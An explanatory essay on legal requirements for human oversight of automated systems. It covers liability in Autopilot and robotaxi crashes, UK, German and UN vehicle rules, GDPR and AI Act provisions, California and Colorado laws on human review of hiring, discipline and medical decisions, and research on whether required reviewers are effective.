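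Vasquez may still deserve blame, but the outcome was flawed because prosecutors charged only her, while the organisation that designed her job settled with Herzberg's family.

### A jury divides the blame

A civil court can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Two people were standing beside the SUV; Naibel Benavides Leon was killed and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

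The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had oversold it. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

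The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups object to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending that summer.

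The business groups have a point about predictability, because a carmaker can't easily know in advance which safeguards a jury will expect. But if industry custom set the limit of the duty, a manufacturer could have defended poor safeguards in 2024 by pointing out that 11 of 14 systems had them. The verdict gives manufacturers a financial reason to design for drivers who drop their phones, though the strength of that reason depends mostly on whether the $200 million award is upheld.

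### Who takes the driver's place in law

Vasquez and McGee were both responsible for watching the road. When a car is allowed to drive with nobody watching, legislators have to decide who takes on the driver's duties.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for a self-driving car between a company and the person in the driving seat. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted if the car runs a red light while driving itself. The user-in-charge must still be fit to take over and has other duties, such as insuring the car.

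When the car issues a "transition demand", it must give the user enough time to respond and must keep driving safely in the meantime. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out, but the car must still respond safely if the user does nothing. If there is no user-in-charge on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an ordinary car is self-driving. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027.

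This mostly keeps responsibility in line with ability, but the handover is the weak point. A user may regain a driver's full duties when the transition ends, while the simulator evidence suggests that their steering could remain unsteady for another half a minute.

Germany has allowed Level 3 since 2017. The driver may turn away from the road but must stay ready to respond. A 2021 law also allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, but it requires a person, usually in a control room, to act as "technical supervisor". The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a van is blocking its lane beside a solid line, it stops safely and proposes a way around. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

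Under German law, the remote supervisor decides whether a departure from the normal rules is justified, but the vehicle must not carry out even an approved manoeuvre if it would put people in immediate danger. This division seems sensible, because the supervisor can interpret an unusual scene but sees it through cameras and over a connection that may lag.

The UN's vehicle regulations apply in many countries, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU, but not in the United States. Regulation 157, which dates from 2020, covers automated lane keeping and at first allowed it only at speeds up to 60 km/h. The car must keep checking that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate movements, in the last 30 seconds. A takeover request must interrupt anything the driver is watching on the car's built-in screen.

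Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers Level 2 assistance. The driver remains responsible, and the car must monitor the driver's engagement and escalate its warnings. In January 2026, a UN working party completed a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require manufacturers to present a structured argument, with evidence, that their system is safe and to report on how it performs in use, rather than prescribe one function in detail.

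In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, a division that works badly when the vehicle drives itself. Federal policy on automated driving consists mainly of guidance, existing vehicle safety standards and, since 2021, an order requiring companies to report crashes. There is no federal standard for how well a Level 2 car must monitor its driver, and in March 2026 the NTSB called the need for one urgent. A federal rule will require automatic emergency braking on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029, although the regulator wants to extend the deadline to 2031.

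Thirty-six states and the District of Columbia have their own laws, regulations or policies on highly automated vehicles, according to Mueller. Some let a car operate without a licensed driver on board, generally if it can reach a safe stop by itself. Many prevent cities from adding requirements. Details such as traffic tickets have taken longer to settle. Until July 2026, police in California could stop a driverless car that broke a traffic law but had nobody to ticket. They can now send the manufacturer a notice.

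### Remote staff

Robotaxis have no human driver, but people still assist them remotely. Waymo, the largest American operator, runs Level 4 cars that can request help from a remote employee in confusing situations, such as a closed road or a police officer's gestures. The employee looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software determines how to use the advice. Waymo says its staff don't steer. Tesla told a US senator in 2026 that its remote staff can drive a car directly, but only at low speed and as a last resort.

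The difference matters because it affects how much time the person has. Someone who answers a question can take several seconds while the car waits, much as an AI agent might wait for an approval. Steering remotely involves all the problems of a sudden handover, plus a delay in the video.

Advice from remote staff can also be wrong. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The employee incorrectly answered no, and the car then illegally drove past the bus.

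In late 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars needed help every four to five miles. In February 2026 Waymo told a senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not all the cars are on the road at once, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 at a time.

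Such ratios depend on cars needing help at different times. If 43 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, their assistant is busy for about 22 minutes of that hour. If something makes every car send a request every five minutes, the assistant gets more than four hours of work each hour. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in the intersections. A staffing rule should therefore set a maximum waiting time for hours of high demand as well as a ratio of cars to people.

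### How safe the robotaxis are

The best independent comparison so far, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. For crashes that a person would typically report to the police, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

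In Phoenix the rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but in San Francisco it was only 35% lower, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, it was 4% higher. The comparison also depends on judgment. Robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported, about a fifth of the total. A somewhat different standard would change the percentages, but only a very different one would erase a gap this large.

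The study's sample is too small to show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse at avoiding fatal crashes. American drivers have recently had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 50 million miles of ordinary driving would involve less than one death.

The findings don't extend to other companies either, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. A crash involving a Cruise car shows why that matters. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the car's path. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, because its software had misjudged the collision. Almost any driver would have known that someone might be under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

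Waymo's crash rate is also the result of cars and remote staff working together, so the crash reports can't show how the cars would do with fewer assistants or slower responses. An operator that wants to assign more cars to each assistant would have to test the effect separately.

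## Writing the human's part into law

A vehicle statute can assign duties to whoever sits in the driving seat. Hiring, lending and insurance have no equivalent position, so legislators who want a person involved have to specify which decisions need one and when that person acts. They have mainly used four techniques: restricting decisions made without a person, imposing duties on those who build and use the software, giving people a right to human review afterwards, and reserving decisions for a licensed profession.

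The example of a rejected job applicant shows how the first three differ. Suppose a logistics company receives 600 applications for planning jobs. Software from an outside vendor scores each one from 0 to 100 and emails a rejection to the 500 people who scored below 60. One of them, a woman whose application nobody at the company has seen, scored 48 because the software treated her two years caring for her father as unemployment.

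### Limits on decisions made without a person

The recitals of the GDPR, the explanatory text at the front of the law, give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of the solely automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. In the EU, the company therefore needs one of the article's three exceptions. Consent is a weak one, because somebody who wants the job can hardly refuse. Another is necessity, and the EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have to sift them automatically. This company would struggle to argue that, because reading the 500 rejected applications at four minutes each would take about 33 hours. It therefore has to put a person into the decision or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

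The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because the company could have a recruiter click "confirm" on all 500 rejections and argue that a person had decided. The SCHUFA ruling limits this defence. If the recruiter draws strongly on the score, the vendor has also made an automated decision and needs its own exception. The vendor would have trouble finding an exception that applies, because it has no contract with the applicant and is not entering into one.

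The ruling doesn't settle how strongly a decision must draw on a score for the rule to apply. A recruiter who interviews one in five low scorers is a harder case than a bank that almost always refuses them. The EU's Court of Justice also left the German court to decide whether a national statute on credit scoring could serve as an exception, though it expressed doubts about the statute.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed restating Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are lawful. The change would also let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The 33 hours of reading would then no longer matter, although the applicant could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards. The proposal is under negotiation, and the existing wording applies for now.

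Britain has already moved further in that direction. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, replaced the old Article 22. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B still restricts significant decisions of this kind when they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Other significant decisions may generally be fully automated if the organisation informs people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention, as Article 22C requires. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

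A British employer could therefore lawfully send the 500 emails, as long as the software used no sensitive data and the safeguards were in place. The applicant's main protection now comes after the decision rather than before it.

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers employees facing discipline or dismissal. It doesn't cover hiring, so it would not help the applicant. The state privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions do cover hiring by larger businesses. No other American state had a similar ban when the legislature passed the bill, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

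Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss somebody. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The employee gets a written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated its output, and can ask for a description of their data that the system used.

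A dispute about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore shows what this could change. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's productivity system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors, according to *No Robo Bosses Act*, on the blog SmarterArticles (2026). Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time staff and dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in just over a year.

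SB 947 would require somebody to examine each case in which the employer relied primarily on the system, so an available override would not be enough. But the examination could be superficial, because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a scanner was idle for 40 minutes because a conveyor had jammed, the log would correctly show the idle time, and a reviewer who read only the log would confirm the warning. The bill lists witness interviews and personnel files among the other information a reviewer may use, but it doesn't require the reviewer to consult them. The version before the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment at its June hearing (*SB 947*, 2026) would have required an independent investigation, which would probably have revealed the jam.

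The statute also doesn't define the boundary between "solely" and "primarily", or between "primarily" and some lesser degree of reliance. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* raised the first problem about SB 7, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The second problem matters more in practice because an employer that relies only somewhat on a score owes the employee neither corroboration nor a notice. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The undefined standards give employees as much reason to complain as employers.

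### Duties on those who build and use the system

While laws of the first kind regulate a decision itself, the EU's AI Act regulates the equipment and staffing behind it. The act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses it. Here the vendor is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. The act lists software that filters job applications as a high-risk use.

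Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

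| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | The manual warns that scores are less reliable for people with career gaps |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The screen shows the application before the score |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The score of 48 comes with the factors that lowered it |
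| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | One click moves an applicant to the shortlist |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | The recruiter can halt the overnight emails |

The right-hand column is only one reading of the article. A vendor might claim that a banner warning against relying too much on the score satisfies point (b), and the text doesn't clearly rule this out. The article also doesn't set a minimum time per case or require anyone to look at every case. A system that rejects people automatically can comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

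The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each person wrongly accepted one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same false match one time in a hundred. But two people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake, and the second check helps even less if the second person knows the first one's answer.

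Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter on video. A security contractor had also picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the theft only on the same video, so her confirmation added little. The European rule that two people must separately verify a match is aimed at this kind of error. However, EU or national law can drop the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where such errors can do the most harm.

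Article 26 covers the deployer, here the logistics company. The company must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the system on them. Breaches of Article 14 or 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

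"Support" may be the most useful word in the article. A recruiter who has to check 500 rejections in one morning has formal authority and perhaps the competence, but a company that sets such a quota is arguably not supporting the oversight. This isn't explicit in the article, so a regulator or court would have to infer it.

None of these duties applies yet. Articles 14 and 26 were to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days before that deadline, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the same law, attribute the postponement to late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the bodies that will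 supervise and certify systems.

The amendment left the wording of both articles unchanged but narrowed their reach. The Commission can limit Article 14 for certain products where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act, used hiring software as an example of this exemption. She told Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a product marketed before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

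The size of the gap depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors now often replace the AI models inside their products, sometimes several times a year. If a new model is a significant change in design, most hiring software will come under the act fairly soon. If it isn't, a vendor has good reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028, to keep its product outside the act.

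In the meantime, employers have a duty to train the people who use AI, but it is much weaker than what Article 26 will require of the recruiter. Under the amended Article 4, they must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

If the applicant applies in 2028 and the software is covered, the recruiter should be able to see that a career gap lowered her score and have the power to reverse the rejection. The applicant doesn't have to know about the problem or ask for anything, but Article 14 gives her no right to have anyone open her file.

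### A right to human review afterwards

Where a fully automated decision is lawful because of a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Britain's Article 22C and the EU's consumer credit directive give similar rights. These laws require an organisation to have somebody available who can reopen a case, but they specify little about who that should be. The reviewer might be a colleague of the person who chose the software, and might have only the score to review.

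To contest a decision, people also need to know how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation, not just a formula, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If trade secrets were at stake, the company had to show them to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

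An explanation of this kind could help the job applicant a great deal. If she were told that a two-year gap had lowered her score by 15 points, and that she would have scored 63 without it, she could write back about her father. Article 86 of the AI Act will add its own right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. That article was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems were postponed. She probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

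Review on request also reaches few of the people it is meant to help. Suppose 25 of the 500 rejections are mistakes, and one rejected applicant in ten asks for a review. If wrongly rejected applicants are no more likely to ask than the others, the company reviews 50 applications and finds two or three of the 25 mistakes, even if the reviewer misses none. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours, about half the time needed to read all 500 quickly at the start.

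A successful challenge can also come too late. A bank that finds a mistake can still lend the money, but the logistics company may have filled its last vacancy by the time a reviewer agrees with the applicant. An employer could avoid this by holding back final offers until the period for requesting a review has passed, but neither Article 22 nor Article 22C expressly requires this.

| Technique | What it does for the applicant if it works | How it can fail her |
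|---|---|---|
| Limit on automated decisions | Someone reads her application before the company rejects her | A recruiter confirms 500 rejections in an hour, or she applies in Britain, where automation is generally lawful |
| Duties on vendor and employer | The recruiter can see why she scored 48 and reverse the result | Nobody opens her file, or the software is old enough to be exempt |
| Review afterwards | Someone considers her explanation and can change the decision | She never asks, or the job has gone |

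The three techniques cover some of each other's gaps. A British review would be better if the vendor had built a screen that showed the reasons for a score, and the European limit on automated decisions would be more effective if the recruiter had such a screen. An applicant in the EU may have all three, but not before December 2027 and only if the software isn't exempt.

### Decisions that only a licensed professional may make

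The fourth technique specifies who the person must be. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software in assessing whether treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The restriction applies to adverse decisions, so an insurer can still automate approvals, as the imaginary benefits office did.

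SB 1120 is unusually specific about what the professional has to consider, with good reason. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. If the figures are right, licensed doctors signed the refusals without enough time to read the files, so a licence requirement alone would not have prevented this.

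In September 2026 California extended the technique to clinics and hospitals. The law described in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars them from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function reserved by law for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. Without the second ban, a clinic could get around the first by having an assistant follow the AI's instructions. Reminders and record-keeping that need no professional judgment are exempt. Clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional who uses AI advice can still exercise independent judgment.

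Critics of the bill objected that it did not distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them, according to a paper for the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The final text makes some distinction with the word "independently" but doesn't define the word. If an AI system reads a scan and a doctor signs the report after five seconds, it is debatable which of them performed the function.

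A law signed the same day bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

Illinois goes further for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions, even if they approve the output. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The act exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, and it is unclear how far the act covers general chatbots when users describe their depression to them.

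Reserving a task for a profession does more harm when people cannot get an appointment. *SB 903* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a similar bill, attributed the rapid spread of AI in mental health partly to an overburdened care system. If the law rules out an AI system, a patient who cannot find a therapist may get no help at all, or may turn to a chatbot the law does not cover. The legislature nevertheless passed the bill, 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

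Unlike the recruiter, a doctor who could lose their licence for signing unread refusals has a personal reason to resist an employer's quota, and can point to a professional duty when doing so. But professions also have an interest in reserving work for themselves, so a legislator should ask for evidence that the licensed person makes better decisions or provides something else that patients need.

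### Protection or legitimacy

These duties can be worthwhile even if a reviewer is no more accurate than the software. Automated systems make decisions at a scale "that vastly exceeds human capabilities", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) analysis, and their mistakes reach the same scale. A badly chosen threshold can reject 500 applicants in one night. Someone with the power to stop the rejection emails limits the damage, even if they would be a mediocre judge of any single application. A legal duty can also strengthen a reviewer's position within the organisation. Under SB 947, an employer may not use an output that its reviewer has found misleading, even if a senior manager wants to.

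The main objection to such laws is that they can make a system look acceptable while adding little protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms and give a false sense of security. Ben Wagner wrote in 2019 about a related problem, "quasi-automation", in which a person merely rubber-stamps automated decisions. According to SmarterArticles, Wagner warned that rules for purely automated decisions then stop applying.

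Such rules can even encourage rubber-stamping. If a law places stricter requirements only on fully automated decisions, a company's cheapest option is to add the least human involvement that a court will accept. The company then avoids those requirements, the applicant gets a rejection that a person has technically approved, and the recruiter becomes the obvious person to blame. The experiments on people working with AI also suggest that a mandatory reviewer may make decisions less accurate as well as slower.

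This objection is strong against laws that require only a person's presence, but weaker against a law that makes the organisation prove what the person did. Green proposes a similar requirement for governments. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification. An agency that couldn't show that its caseworkers catch errors would have to find another safeguard or give up the system.

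Existing laws contain parts of this approach. The AI Act requires logs from remote biometric identification systems to identify the two people who verified each match, so an investigator can find and question them. SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer once it is clear that a system was used. The employer must then show either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it met the requirements for corroboration and notice. But the clause applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the statute refers to discipline and termination, so an employer could argue that the burden doesn't shift when it has dismissed somebody.

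The statute also doesn't specify what evidence is enough. An employer might produce a record of the documents the reviewer opened, or only a form with a ticked box. The answer will depend largely on what the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors accept, because SB 947 gives employees no right to sue.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an hour of a manager's time costs $60, a proper one-hour review costs less than the expected penalty only if the state penalises more than 12% of violations. Courts can add injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, which lowers that threshold. But an employer that expects almost no inspections has little financial reason to do more than a token review.

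## Checking that human review is real

A careful review and a token one can leave the same record, a form with a name and a ticked box. An auditor, a judge or a rejected applicant who has only the form can't tell which kind took place. They need to find out whether the reviewer was able to change the outcome, and whether reviewers in that job catch the machine's mistakes.

### What a reviewer needs

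A reviewer must have information that doesn't come from the machine to correct a wrong output. A recruiter who sees only scores can object to the cut-off but cannot tell apart two applicants who both scored 48. A summary by the same software may not help, because it can leave out the fact that the software scored wrongly. The recruiter needs the application itself or the applicant's account.

The reviewer also needs the competence to understand this information, the time to read it, and the power to depart from the output. Finally, departing from the output must not be harder for the reviewer than agreeing with it. If recruiters have to defend every low-scoring candidate they shortlist but are never questioned about rejecting one, they will reject when they are unsure.

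From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reported reasons included lack of time and fear of what supervisors would do.

All five conditions are necessary, and one cannot replace another. Cigna's doctors, for example, reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each file, which is too little time for even an expert to review it. The legal standard of "meaningful human involvement" covers four of the conditions by requiring that the reviewer have the information, time, competence and power to change the outcome. The fifth is that the reviewer is not penalized for disagreeing. Such a penalty is easy to overlook because it rarely appears in written procedures.

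In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two requirements for meaningful human control, which *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises as tracking and tracing. Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons, and tracing means that its behaviour can be traced to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility. Both apply to the whole system, including its designers, so an airbag could meet them although it inflates without anyone's approval. Hiring software that treats two years of caring for a parent as unemployment fails to track a relevant reason, even if an excellent reviewer corrects the few cases they see.

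Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four requirements for an overseer: causal power over the system, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Power, information and competence closely match the first two. Self-control covers problems such as fatigue, which more time per case only partly addresses. The requirement about intentions adds the most, because a reviewer who is protected from punishment has one less reason to approve everything but may still not care about the applicant or may share the system's bias.

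### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the adopted text, quoted in Staney's (2026) *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a score, rank or recommendation about a person is presumed to have influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption only with evidence.

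In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. An employer has no such evidence if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

The employer can show that four of the five conditions were met: the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information, "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the authority and the expertise for it. The employer can also show that the decision went against the system's output.

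If an employer rebuts the presumption, the law's main duties don't apply to the decision. Otherwise, the employer must send a rejected candidate an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days without help from AI, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The presumption doesn't settle whether the employer discriminated against anyone.

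Business groups objected to an earlier draft because a decision may match a score without being caused by it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (automated decision-making technology) states, "Correlation between an ADMT output and a decision does not establish causation." That is true, since a good recruiter and a good tool should often agree. But the employer has the files and logs and the applicant does not, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence. An employer can measure the scores' influence by hiding them from the recruiter in a random tenth of cases. If low scorers get interviews just as often when the recruiter can see their scores as when the scores are hidden, the scores are probably making little difference.

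The most convincing record is a judgment the reviewer wrote down before seeing the score. The score can't have shaped that judgment, although software may still have chosen which applications the reviewer saw. One of the two standards in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed such a record as evidence for the employer.

According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the statute requires review after a complaint to be done by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also addressed the fifth condition by barring senior managers from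 steering the reviewer and requiring protection from retaliation. Employers would have had to keep timestamps, a list of the evidence available to the reviewer and written reasons. Less sensibly, the draft treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, even though a reviewer who has the power to reverse a decision may use it badly.

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to fix a violation. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) criticises that phrase as undefined. A court order also suspends enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

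California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, make it easier for a reviewer to take a system out of scope. They apply only if a business decides without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), to count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Time isn't a separate condition, so a regulator who objected to reviews of one minute per case would have to argue that this is too short to do the required analysis.

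### Uber, Ola and the duty to inquire

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put a similar burden on Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The company argued that people had made the decisions, because members of a specialist team had to agree on each deactivation. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the team had or that its involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act". In a parallel case, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the main criteria behind drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles and how it used them.

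The Uber ruling helps other claimants because the drivers didn't have to prove that the reviewers had been careless, which would have been very hard to do from outside the company. If a company cannot show what the first reviewer did, adding a second reviewer's signature doesn't help it.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to inform them, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

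British public officials' duty to inquire predates AI. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), a dispute about a council's plans for its schools, Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". An official who refuses a benefit because of a risk score, without opening the claimant's letter, may therefore act unlawfully even though the official had full power to decide otherwise.

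The duty doesn't bind private companies, and courts generally let officials decide how much inquiry is enough, unless no reasonable official could have been satisfied with it. But a related duty can require checks on the software itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex.

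In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee and adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator, but the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

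### How required reviewers perform

Of the 41 oversight policies that Ben Green surveyed, some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion over whether to follow the system's output, and some require that the human contribution be "meaningful", for example through explanations or training. Green compared the policies' assumptions with existing experiments, and he did not test how well people oversaw systems under the policies. His survey is therefore good evidence that lawmakers had little basis for expecting oversight to work, but it cannot show that oversight failed under every policy.

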